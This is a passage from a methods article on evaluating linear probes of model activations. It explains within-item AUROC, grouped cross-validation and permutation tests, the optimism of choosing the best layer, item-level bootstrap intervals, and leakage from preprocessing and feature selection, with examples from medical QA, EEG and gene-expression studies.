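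The same thing happens when a model's own sampled answers replace the fixed options, because some questions have mostly correct samples and others mostly wrong ones. If a model gets 90% of its samples right on half the questions and 10% on the other half, a probe that detects only which half a question belongs to reaches an AUROC of 0.90 across all samples, but 0.5 within any single question.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a logistic regression on activations recorded just before the final answer, using 10,000 questions from a trivia dataset, and tested it on four factual benchmarks with 1,000 questions and 10 sampled answers each. They computed a pooled AUROC over all samples and a within-question AUROC that compared only samples from the same question. The within-question AUROC was 0.650 for one model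 and 0.637 for the other, and it was lower than the pooled AUROC on every dataset, by 0.07 to 0.24. Using the probe to choose among a question's samples worked about as well as taking the most frequent answer. A claim that a probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one should therefore be supported by a within-question metric, or at least by comparing the pooled AUROC with a within-item shuffle.

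### The groups argument in scikit-learn

The function permutation_test_score in scikit-learn runs a permutation test on any cross-validated score. According to the documentation, when the "groups" argument is given, the function permutes labels only among rows with the same group identifier and passes the identifiers to the cross-validator, which uses them if it splits by group.

In the running example, using GroupKFold with question numbers as groups keeps each question's rows together in the split and shuffles labels within each question, which is the correct test. With a row-level splitter and the same groups, the function still shuffles within questions but no longer uses the question numbers to split the data, so the shuffled scores average about 0.1, which reveals the leak. Without groups, the same row-level splitter gives shuffled scores around 0.5, which don't reveal the leak.

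Shuffling labels within items changes nothing if all rows of an item share one label, or if every row has its own item identifier. Every shuffled score then equals the real one (provided that the folds and the training are the same each time), and the p-value is 1 however good the probe is. This problem affects researchers who split the data correctly, because a grouped splitter needs the item groups, and supplying them also restricts the shuffle to rows within the same item. If only some items have mixed labels, the others keep their real labels in every shuffle, which can leave part of the signal in the baseline.

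A researcher can get around this by computing the grouped folds first, passing them to the function as a fixed list, and leaving out the groups. The function then shuffles labels across all rows, which gives the right mean but too little spread, as in the example of the 100 documents. A researcher whose items each have one label therefore needs a short loop that draws one new label per item, gives it to all the item's rows, and reruns the cross-validation.

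A row-level splitter can also keep questions whole by accident. scikit-learn's KFold does not shuffle rows by default, so if the 2,000 candidates are stored question by question, each of five consecutive 400-row folds contains exactly 100 whole questions. This grouping breaks if someone sorts the table by label, drops a few rows or turns on shuffling. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a more reliable safeguard, a check in the code that no question has answers in both the training and the test data.

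### Groups wider than a question

Keeping a question's four candidates together is enough only if the questions are independent of each other. Often they are not, because several questions may concern the same passage or image, or the dataset may contain the same question in different words.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much this matters on benchmarks for models that process images and video. Their audit tests whether a benchmark's questions can be answered without the images or video, using five-fold cross-validation of a text-only classifier on the test questions and their answers. They ran one version of the audit twice, once with random folds and once with folds that kept all questions about a scene or image together. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on features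 such as the type of object in the question.

| Benchmark | Reference score | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor scenes) | 34.0, most frequent answers | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 41.8, uniform guessing | 56.1 | 55.7 |

On VSI-Bench, grouping removed 4.2 of the 9 points above the reference. Most of the drop was in questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, probably because the answers for one video constrain each other. A classifier that has learned from one question that the lamp appears before the chair can use this in another question about the same video. This is the upward bias expected when related rows agree. Brown and colleagues also ran the audit with a fine-tuned language model, whose gain over its untrained score fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The effect of a faulty split therefore depends on the classifier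 as well as the data.

On CV-Bench, grouping by image barely changed the score, because the main regularities hold across images. In questions about which object is closer to the camera, books were the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offered them, and bookcases in none of 42. A classifier can learn this pattern from some images and apply it to others. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting the scores with and without grouping, since the difference estimates how much the classifier gained from seeing other questions about the same scene.

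Item-grouped folds and within-item shuffling do not rule out shortcuts based on option texts, which often repeat across questions. If "all of the above" is correct whenever it occurs, a probe can learn this from the training questions and use it on new ones, because item-grouped folds allow the same option text to appear in both. Shuffling labels within each item breaks the link between the text and the label, so the real score will be well above the shuffled one. To detect this shortcut, the researcher can train a classifier on the option texts alone, using the same folds, or hold out all questions that contain a given option.

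Paraphrased questions are more dangerous than divided candidates because they inflate scores. Suppose each question occurs in two wordings with the same four options, and the folds keep the candidates of each wording together but not the two wordings. Then 80% of the test questions have a counterpart in training. A probe that memorizes which option was correct gets all of these right and a quarter of the rest, so its top-1 score is 85% even if it has learned nothing about the subject. All wordings of a question therefore have to be grouped as one item.

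How much a wider group changes the result depends on how many rows it joins. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested whether word counts alone could predict the labels of 400 prompts, of which only 395 were distinct. Forcing identical texts into the same fold changed the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993, while permuted labels averaged 0.515. Five repeats among 400 prompts could not have changed much, but the grouping was still worth doing because nobody could know its effect beforehand.

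The right unit can differ within a single study. Yu and colleagues used BBQ, a test of social bias with several questions per context. They kept each group of related contexts in one fold when they measured how activations vary with the model's preferences, and they resampled those groups to compute confidence intervals for their steering experiments.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) applies the rule to many datasets, splitting on whatever natural unit makes rows similar, such as a prompt, a court or a magazine. For data from homepage snapshots, balancing the topics of the two classes removed one confound but not a leak through context shared by items from the same snapshot. A classifier had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 in an earlier estimate free of the confound, and the paper treats this sort of excess as a sign of leakage.

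The same paper assigns units to the training or test set with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns an identifier into a number. For example, the remainder after dividing that number by five could determine the fold. Existing questions keep their assignments when new ones are added, whereas adding a few questions to a random shuffle with a fixed seed changes the whole assignment and may move a question from the training set to the test set. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses hashes of item identity to divide multiple-choice questions into three parts, one for building a method, one for fixing the remaining choices and one for a single final test.

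Units can also overlap. Question 1 may share a passage with question 2, which shares an unusual option with question 3. The safe procedure is to link any two questions that share something and assign each chain of linked questions to one fold. This works for passages and paraphrases but not for common options, because a phrase that occurs in half the questions would put all those questions into one group. The researcher then has to test for that phrase separately.

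Larger groups leave fewer independent units, which increases the uncertainty. If the 500 questions came from 50 passages of ten questions each, and a probe always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the standard deviation of a useless probe's top-1 score would be 6.1 points instead of 1.9. Real questions are less closely related, so the true value would be somewhere in between. The confidence interval should use the same unit as the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* computes its intervals by resampling questions rather than answers, with replacement, and uses the same resamples when it compares two methods. It also computes chance exactly from the number of correct answers in each question's group. If several answers tie for a probe's top score, the credit is the fraction of them that are correct.

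## Medical exam answers: shared facts and the choice of the best layer

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tests whether probes for correct medical answers still work when the writing style changes. In it, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto measured the effect of separating a question from its rewordings. Their results also show how much reporting only the best layer can raise a probe's score.

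### One fact in eight versions

Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong option, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite both pairs in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. In slang, a question about right-sided heart failure reads "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol". Each of the 500 facts therefore supplies eight rows, for 4,000 in total.

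The researchers asked four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether the answer in each row was medically correct. They recorded activations at every second layer, which gave 13 to 17 layers per model. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the textbook versions of 400 facts (800 rows) and tested it on the other 100 facts. They always kept a fact's correct and wrong answers on the same side of the split. The activations had at least 2,304 dimensions and there were only 800 training rows, so the probes could easily memorise the training labels.

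### How much the shared facts added

The textbook test always used the 100 held-out facts. For the other styles, an earlier version of the evaluation used all 500 facts, including the 400 whose textbook versions were the training data. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Style of the test rows | All 500 facts | 100 held-out facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | – | 0.780 | – |
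| Patient | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.027 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.073 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.027 |
| Mean drop from textbook | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.042 |

(The paper's main results table lists the textbook average as 0.775, but the published drop of 0.095 implies an average of 0.780.) The overlap raised the scores of the other styles but not the textbook score, so it hid almost half of the drop.

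Scores rose because all versions of an answer share a label. A probe that has memorised the textbook version of a wrong answer as wrong will also classify any similar activation as wrong, including that of the same answer in slang. Keeping a fact's correct and wrong answers together guards only against the opposite bias, which lowers scores.

We can estimate how well the probes did on the rewritten training facts. Of the 500 facts, 80% were training facts and 20% were new. If comparisons between a training fact and a new one succeed at a rate halfway between the two pure cases, then

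AUROC(all facts) = 0.8 × AUROC(training facts) + 0.2 × AUROC(new facts)

This gives 0.72 on training facts and 0.63 on new ones for clinical notes, 0.76 and 0.73 for the patient style, and 0.73 and 0.70 for slang. These gains are small next to the 90% that a memorising probe reached on exact copies with random labels. Memorising a textbook activation helps a probe on the rewritten version only if the two activations are similar.

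Even so, the overlap was large enough to reverse a ranking. Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on the other styles, and those trained on clinical notes scored 0.792 on the textbook versions of all 500 facts, higher than the 0.780 of probes trained on textbook prose. On held-out facts, the clinical-note probes scored only 0.731.

The inflation can be much larger when the rows of an item are nearly identical. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover spelling information, such as the most frequent letter of a word in the prompt. In early runs with only about 100 different words, a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted this letter with an accuracy of 1.000 under a random split. With folds grouped by word, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 achieved by always predicting the most common answer.

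The grouped score was also misleading, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. After the researchers enlarged the pool to 6,000 words, grouped folds gave 0.845 against a majority baseline of 0.256. The larger pool may not explain the whole improvement, because the early and late runs also differed in the number of examples and the layers probed. Still, a low grouped score from few items can mean that the probe had too little training data rather than that there was no signal to find.

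### The best layer under shuffled labels

As a control, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the textbook training labels and retrained the probes. They highlight the mean AUROC over all layers, 0.488, which is close to chance. But their results with real labels come from the best layer for each model and style, so they should be compared with the best-layer results under shuffled labels, which the paper also reports.

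| Style | Real labels, best layer | Shuffled labels, best layer | Highest shuffled score of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.539 | 0.562 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.622 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.612 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.566 |

The textbook result holds against both the all-layer mean and the best-layer null. For clinical notes, the margin is 0.143 over the all-layer mean but only 0.053 over the best-layer null. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.623 on clinical notes with real labels and 0.592 with shuffled ones. Mishra and colleagues do not state how many shuffles they ran or whether they scored them on the same rows, so these margins are rough and cannot be converted to p-values.

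Averaging over the layers cancels a useless probe's errors, while taking the maximum keeps the luckiest one. For L layers with independent errors and a standard deviation of σ, the best score averages

0.5 + σ·m_L

where m_L is the expected maximum of L draws from a standard normal distribution. For 14 layers it is 1.70. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, σ is about 0.041 if the rows are independent, so the best layer of a useless probe would average 0.57.

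The scores of real layers are correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, the common part of the error shifts all layers together and only the rest can help one layer stand out. The expected maximum becomes

0.5 + σ·√(1 − ρ)·m_L

With the same σ and 14 layers, the best score averages 0.57 when ρ is 0, 0.55 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.52 when ρ is 0.9. The medical data contain a clear sign of correlation between layers. For Qwen on the patient style, the best layer under shuffled labels scored only 0.497, so all 14 layers fell below 0.5. If the layers were independent, this would happen about once in 16,000 shuffles.

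### A null distribution for the maximum

Since nobody knows ρ in advance, the researcher has to find the distribution of the maximum by shuffling. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did this for pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini, an independent researcher, scored statements by their position along the main direction in which the activations of true and false partners differ. The procedure was as follows:

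1. Compute the held-out AUROC at every layer, with both statements of a pair in the same fold, and record the highest value, A.
2. Swap "true" and "false" at random within each pair.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with these labels, including the scan over layers, and record the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compute the p-value as in any permutation test, with A as the real score and the recorded maxima as the shuffled ones.

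Each repetition has to use the same swapped labels for all layers. If the researcher drew new labels for each layer, the layers' scores would vary more independently than they do in the real analysis, and the maxima would be too high.

With 45 pairs and the 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer's score with shuffled labels averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of shuffles. A best-layer score of 0.65 would therefore not have been significant at the 5% level, although it may look far above chance. With the real labels, the best layer scored 0.938, which none of 200 shuffles reached. On a more varied set of 250 pairs, the best layer scored only 0.638, but again no shuffle reached it. More pairs mean less random variation, so the threshold for one dataset does not apply to another.

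In the medical study, the same test would swap the labels of a fact's two answers in all four styles together. Taking the maximum over layers within each style gives a p-value for that style. If the researcher also searches across styles and models, the maximum must cover those too. None of this is necessary when the researcher fixes a single statistic in advance, as in the main test of *Excess Separability*.

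A best-layer null cannot rule out answer length as a shortcut. In the rewritten data, correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that counts words reaches AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 on the held-out facts. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained and tested probes on the original exam wording, where word count scores only 0.52. The probes averaged 0.653, so length can't explain the whole signal. But this average is below 0.780, so length or other patterns introduced by the rewriting model could explain part of it.

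### Three rules for choosing a layer

Mishra and colleagues scored every layer on the test facts and reported the highest value, separately for each model and style. This raises real scores for the same reason that it raises shuffled ones. They describe the choice as stable because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. But overlap does not limit the optimism, because among equally good layers, the highest score belongs to the one that chance error raised most. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.03. By the formula above, the best of eight equally good layers would then score too high by 0.04 if their errors were independent, or by 0.01 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

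The drop from textbook to the other styles is a difference between two such maxima, so some of the optimism cancels. How much depends on the selection rule, and the paper compares three:

| Rule | Mean drop |
|---|---|
| One layer per model, with the best average over all four styles | 0.080 |
| A separate best layer for each model and style | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, with the best textbook score | 0.160 |

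The first rule lowers textbook scores somewhat and raises scores on the other styles, which narrows the gap. A researcher without examples of the new styles could follow only the last rule. The second and third rules both maximize textbook scores, so the extra 0.065 must come from lower scores on the other styles. Part of that difference is luck and part is probably real, because the best layer for slang may differ from the best layer for textbook prose. To separate the two, the researcher needs a third set of facts for choosing each style's layer before scoring the test facts.

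The choice of rule also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Mishra and colleagues applied the textbook-trained probes to two other collections of medical questions. AUROC fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams, and by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They call the MedMCQA fall roughly twice as large as the style drop of 0.095. But they measured the falls on MedMCQA and MMLU at the layer with the best textbook score, and the style drop at that layer is 0.160. Under the same rule, then, the change of style lowered AUROC less than the move to MedMCQA but more than the move to MMLU.

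### Choosing the layer on other data

Researchers can choose the layer, like the penalty, by cross-validation within the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer, out of 32, with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training set, taking the earliest if several tie. The folds keep pairs together. Because the evaluation sets are not used to choose the layer, the choice cannot inflate the scores on them.

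*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation on 444 programming tasks. In each of 50 random splits, an inner cross-validation chose the layer and the penalty using only the training tasks. It chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The average test score therefore measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. It does not show that layer 30 is better than its neighbours, which the paper reports are statistically indistinguishable from it.

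Acharya and colleagues used a method that needs less computation on 16 models and eleven spelling tasks. They divided the words into three folds and trained a probe at each of 12 layers. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the highest mean accuracy on the other two folds. Choosing the best layer on the test data instead raised accuracy by an average of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

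Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not fully nested. With folds A, B and C, they chose a layer for A by comparing accuracies on B and C, but the probe they tested on B was trained on A and C, so the labels in A could influence the choice. A fully nested method would choose the layer using only probes trained and tested within B and C. The published optimism of up to 0.019 may therefore be slightly too low. They also ran no control with random labels.

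### Why the optimism is sometimes ten times larger

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in neural networks that process electrical recordings of the brain. They chose a layer s* on validation data and computed a selection penalty,

π = max over layers of the test score − test score at s*

Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and initialisation, π averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of them, an intermediate layer beat the output layer when the researchers chose it on the test data but did worse than the output layer when they chose it on validation data. In one of these, the LuMamba model on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls, the intermediate layer's advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

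The formula for the expected maximum explains most of the contrast with the spelling study. Acharya and colleagues had 800 examples per task. At an accuracy of 80%, σ is about 0.014, and the best of 12 equally good, independent layers would score 0.023 too high on average. Correlation between layers reduces this bias, which fits the observed range. The Alzheimer's test set has only 159 five-second windows from four people. If a probe's errors depend on the person, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 159, and σ is much larger.

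π also contains something other than luck. When the validation recordings come from a few other people, they may favour a layer that is truly worse, and the loss from that choice adds to π. A small validation set can therefore make the penalty large even if the test maximum is only slightly optimistic.

The shape of the layer profile also matters. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that the partial correlations of the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in each tested model. When the profile is this smooth, little of the best layer's score comes from error specific to that layer. The small difference is stronger evidence of this than overlapping confidence intervals, which can occur even when scores are 0.05 apart. However, a smooth profile does not rule out errors that all layers share. On a separate test split, nine of the paper's 12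 models scored lower than on the validation data, and the mean absolute difference across models was 4.3%.

The same reasoning applies to the measured effect of shared facts in the medical study. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each test set. Chance inflates a maximum over scores from 200 rows more than one over scores from 1,000 rows, so the held-out scores were probably more inflated than the scores on all facts. The true effect of the overlap may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.042.

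### Resampling whole facts

Confidence intervals also have to account for the grouping of answers by fact. Mishra and colleagues computed theirs with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new test sets. They drew 100 facts at random, with replacement, from the 100 test facts, kept both answers to each fact together, and recomputed the AUROC. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

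Drawing individual rows instead treats them all as independent evidence. Suppose a probe is right on 70% of N rows, with m rows per item, and the correlation between success on two rows of the same item is c. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / N) × √(1 + (m − 1)c)

Row resampling misses the second factor. If the researcher pooled all eight versions of the 100 test facts, N would be 800 and m would be 8:

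| Correlation within a fact | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% ± 3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% ± 5.6 points |
| 1 | 70% ± 9.0 points |

Row resampling would give ± 3.2 points in all three cases. At a correlation of 1, the test set contains only 100 independent results.

When each fact has two answers with opposite labels, resampling rows can make the interval for AUROC too wide as well as too narrow. The interval is too narrow when the probe tends to rank both answers well or both badly. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case of bad ranking, in which a probe gave the wrong answer to a question about p-values a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. The interval is too wide when the probe gives high scores to both answers for some facts and low scores to both for others. These shifts partly cancel in the AUROC when the pairs are kept together, but resampling rows breaks up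 the pairs and loses the cancellation. Resampling whole facts gives the right width in both situations.

The fact-level interval still doesn't account for the choice of layer. It describes how one trained probe's score would vary over new test facts. If that probe was chosen because it scored best on the same facts used to compute the interval, the whole interval is too high. Choosing the layer on other facts beforehand avoids this problem.

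All four styles use the same test facts, so the researcher can compare two styles by computing the difference between their AUROCs in each resample. This is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. An easy or difficult fact affects both scores in the same resample, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than it would be if each style were resampled separately.

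The bootstrap also needs enough items. Mishra and colleagues report that probes did better on rare diseases than on common ones, with non-overlapping intervals in four combinations of model and style. One of these is Llama-3-8B on textbook prose, where the AUROC for rare diseases was 1.00 with an interval from 1.0 to 1.0. There were only four facts in this group, and all the correct answers scored above all the wrong ones, so every resample gives 1.00 again. Mishra and colleagues note that the textbook intervals for rare diseases are unreliable, but they still count this combination among the four with non-overlapping intervals.

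## Recordings from patients: where to fit the scaler, the features and the penalty

Like the choice of layer, other decisions can leak information from the test rows. Before training a probe, researchers often rescale the activations, compress them or keep only the most promising dimensions, and they have to set the strength of the penalty. Each of these steps should use only training rows. If a step also uses test rows, the damage depends mainly on whether it uses the labels. Two 2026 studies of medical data give examples of steps that use labels and steps that don't.

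### Holding out whole patients

Marzieh Zare's *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* examines neural networks pretrained on EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded at the scalp. One task was to distinguish seizures from other activity in 23 children with epilepsy. Zare used 9,712 four-second epochs, with three non-seizure epochs for each seizure epoch. A network called REVE converted each epoch into 512 numbers, which serve as the activations.

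Each fold held out one patient, and the procedure for a fold was as follows:

1. Fit a principal component analysis (PCA) to the other 22 patients' epochs. PCA finds the directions in which the rows vary most, and Zare kept the first 200.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each component over the same epochs, and standardise the components.
3. Train a logistic regression with C = 1.
4. Apply the fitted PCA, scaler and probe to the held-out patient's epochs, and compute the AUROC.

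The AUROC averaged 0.793 over the patients. Zare then repeated the procedure 100 times, each time shuffling the labels within each patient. The shuffled scores averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and none reached 0.793. Each AUROC compares epochs from a single patient, so differences between patients cannot account for the result.

Other baselines were harder to beat. An untrained copy of REVE scored 0.691, and a nonlinear classifier with handcrafted EEG features scored 0.739. The 95% confidence interval for REVE's lead over the handcrafted features runs from −0.4 to 11.2 points, so Zare does not claim that REVE is better.

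*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) measures how much scores rise when the same patients are in both the training and test sets. It uses two public datasets of voice recordings. One has 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease, and the task is to identify who has the disease. The other has 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, and the task is to predict how severe their symptoms are.

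| Task and metric | Split by recording | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, AUROC, main comparison | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Diagnosis, AUROC, only the grouping changed | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Severity, R² | 0.105 | −0.037 |

The main comparison also changed the class weights and the type of split, so the second row is the better measure of the leak. The leak raises the score because all of a person's recordings share a diagnosis. R² is the share of the variance the predictions explain, and a negative value means they are worse than always predicting the mean. The severity model relied most on age, which differs between patients but hardly changes for any one patient, so it had probably learned to identify patients.

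Without patient identifiers, the correct split may be impossible. Zare had to split a Korean dementia dataset by recording for this reason. Using a list from the dataset's creators, Zare could still test on recordings from patients who were not in the training set. On these recordings, handcrafted features scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565. The gap was about five points wider on a test set that included patients from the training set, so a leak may help one method more than another.

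### Why standardisation changes an L2 probe

Standardisation gives every dimension the same spread. The researcher computes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of dimension j over the training rows, then transforms every row, including the test rows, with

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

In cross-validation, each training fold has its own μⱼ and σⱼ.

Without a penalty, rescaling a dimension would make no difference to the probe's best fit. If the dimension's values become ten times larger, a coefficient ten times smaller gives the same scores. But the L2 penalty depends on the squared coefficients, so the penalty for using a dimension changes with its units.

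Suppose two dimensions are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 0.1. To change the score by 2 for each standard deviation, the probe needs a coefficient of 0.2 on the first and 20 on the second. The squared coefficients are 0.04 and 400, so the second dimension will have almost no influence on the penalised probe, only because of its units. After standardisation, both coefficients are 2 and their squares are 4. A value of C chosen for raw activations therefore has a different effect on standardised ones.

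The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In the seizure task, Zare standardised after PCA, so the penalty treats minor and major components equally. With raw components, the penalty would favour those with the largest variance.

To add the probe's direction to the model's activations, a researcher has to undo the scaling. A score of w·z corresponds to a coefficient of wⱼ/σⱼ on raw dimension j. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this conversion in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* before using probe directions to steer a model that predicts protein structures.

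The mean and standard deviation should come from training rows because a probe's score is supposed to predict its performance on unseen rows. For a logistic probe, however, computing the mean on all rows gives exactly the same predictions. It only changes the constant subtracted from each feature, and the intercept, which has no penalty, absorbs the difference.

The standard deviation can make a difference because it affects the penalty. In the running example, 1,600 of the 2,000 rows are already in training, so including the other 400 usually changes σⱼ very little. With few rows, the effect can be large. A value used to calculate the mean and standard deviation of N rows cannot lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from that mean. With ten rows, the limit is 3. A test row that is 30 standard deviations from the mean of nine training rows would therefore appear at most 3 away if the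 scaler were fitted on all ten.

### Steps that never use the labels

Many statisticians considered it safe to run any label-free step on the full dataset. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, explicitly allows picking the 1,000 features with the highest variance before cross-validation, arguing that this gives them no unfair advantage because the filter doesn't use the class labels.

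Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that fitting an unsupervised transformation on all the rows before cross-validation can bias the error estimate. They define the bias as the expected error on the validation rows minus the expected error on new rows, for the same fitted transformation and predictor. The bias is zero if the transformation was fixed in advance. If the validation rows helped determine the transformation, the transformed validation rows no longer have the same distribution as transformed new rows.

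Moscovich and Rosset's main example is the textbook's variance filter, followed by linear regression on training sets of 15 to 150 rows. A feature may pass the filter because a few validation rows happen to have extreme values on it. The validation rows are then more extreme on the chosen features than new rows will be. They found that the resulting bias can be large and can lead a researcher to choose a worse model. The bias can be positive or negative, depending on the data, the transformation, the predictor and the sizes of the training and validation sets.

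The practice is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers with cross-validated predictions published in *Science* over a year and a half, and seven of them had run a preprocessing step that didn't use the labels on the full dataset before cross-validating. Two of the seven had standardised their features this way. Moscovich and Rosset also cite a 2015 study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which fitting PCA to all rows made the cross-validated errors too low.

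Shuffled labels cannot detect this kind of leak. PCA and standardisation do not use the labels, so refitting them after a shuffle gives the same result. Even if they were fitted to all rows, the shuffled scores would still be at chance on average, so the researcher has to check the code instead. Because shuffling does not change each fold's PCA and scaler, a permutation test can reuse them and retrain only the later steps.

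Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested a variance filter on a third dataset, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people, and found no inflation. With 1,000 measurements, the AUROC was 0.485 when they filtered on the full dataset and 0.483 when they filtered inside each training fold. This is weak evidence that the filter is harmless, because their classifier, an elastic net (a regression whose penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero), had set all of them to zero. A classifier that ignores every feature scores at chance however the features were chosen. A random forest would have been a better test, since it reached 0.844 with 1,000 measurements filtered inside the folds, but they don't report its score with filtering on the full dataset.

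### Steps that use the labels

On the same blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis also used a t-statistic to rank the measurements by how strongly they differed between patients and controls. This ranking uses the labels. The table gives the AUROC when they ranked on all 59 people and when they ranked inside each training fold.

| Measurements kept | Classifier | Ranked on everyone | Ranked inside each fold |
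|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| 50 | random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| 1,000 | elastic net | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| 1,000 | random forest | 0.932 | 0.753 |

The classifiers and folds were identical, so the selection alone turned a moderate result into an almost perfect one. When it stayed inside the folds, the same selection raised the elastic net from chance to between 0.71 and 0.80.

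Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that selecting genes on the full labelled dataset can make random data look highly predictive. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes this error from a milder one, in which the researcher finds candidate sets of genes on the training data but picks the best set by its validation score. It notes that a fairly large number of publications still contained the more severe error after it had become well known.

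Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated how much selecting features before cross-validation can bias the estimated error. They generated 50 rows in two equal classes, with 5,000 features of pure noise. They kept the 100 features most correlated with the labels over all 50 rows, then cross-validated a classifier that gives each held-out row the label of the most similar training row. The average cross-validation error was 3%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data.

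With 50 rows, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The top 100 of 5,000 features are the most extreme 2%, and their correlations average about 0.38 in absolute value, so the two class averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart on each selected feature. Over 100 independent features, the distance between the class averages grows to √100 × 0.8, or 8 standard deviations. The held-out rows show the same separation because they were used to select the features, whereas new rows would show no separation.

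### Shuffling before or after the selection

A label shuffle exposes this error only if the researcher repeats the selection after each shuffle, as Jalal-Kamali did with the choice of penalty. In the textbook simulation, accuracy would be roughly as follows.

| Labels | Features selected on all rows | Features selected inside each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 50% |
| Shuffled after the selection | 50% | not possible |
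| Shuffled before the selection | 97% | 50% |

When the data contain no signal, shuffling the labels after the selection gives the lowest possible p-value in the permutation test. If the shuffle comes before the selection, the original labels score like any other random labelling, so the p-value is usually unremarkable.

A permutation test that repeats every step for each shuffle is therefore valid even if the selection step uses test data, but 97% is still not an estimate of accuracy on new data.

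Jedryszek and colleagues applied this rule to single features. For each property of a protein, they searched for the single feature that best detected it, which favours features that score well by chance. They therefore repeated the whole search with labels shifted along the protein sequence, and subtracted the resulting score.

They also removed information from the activations by giving all types of local structure the same average within a protein, then tested whether a nonlinear classifier could still tell the types apart. For helices, the AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.652. Because the edit uses labels, it could itself leave a trace of them, so they refitted it with labels permuted within each protein. The AUROC was then between 0.493 and 0.499. This makes such a trace less likely but does not rule it out. The types' averages barely differ under permuted labels, so the edit changes the activations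 much less than it does with real labels.

Neither fold-local fitting nor shuffling the labels helps with a confound present in every fold. Zare trained probes to predict which of two EEG datasets a recording came from, and for all five networks the AUROC was 1.000 with real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones. If most patients in a study came from one hospital and most controls from another, a probe could use differences between the hospitals' recordings to tell patients from controls.

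The blood data had this problem. Datta and Miranda Soberanis inferred from the file names that there were probably two recruitment groups, one with 18 patients and 18 controls and the other with 22 patients and one control. Among patients alone, gene activity predicted the recruitment group with an AUROC of 0.906. They then repeated the diagnosis prediction within the balanced group, where differences in recruitment could not help, and the random forest still scored 0.838.

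### Choosing the penalty

The penalty strength should be chosen the same way as the features, because choosing it by score uses the labels. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured the effect of this choice using data with no signal. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 rows and 6,000 noise features, tuned a classifier by cross-validation on each, and recorded the error at the best setting.

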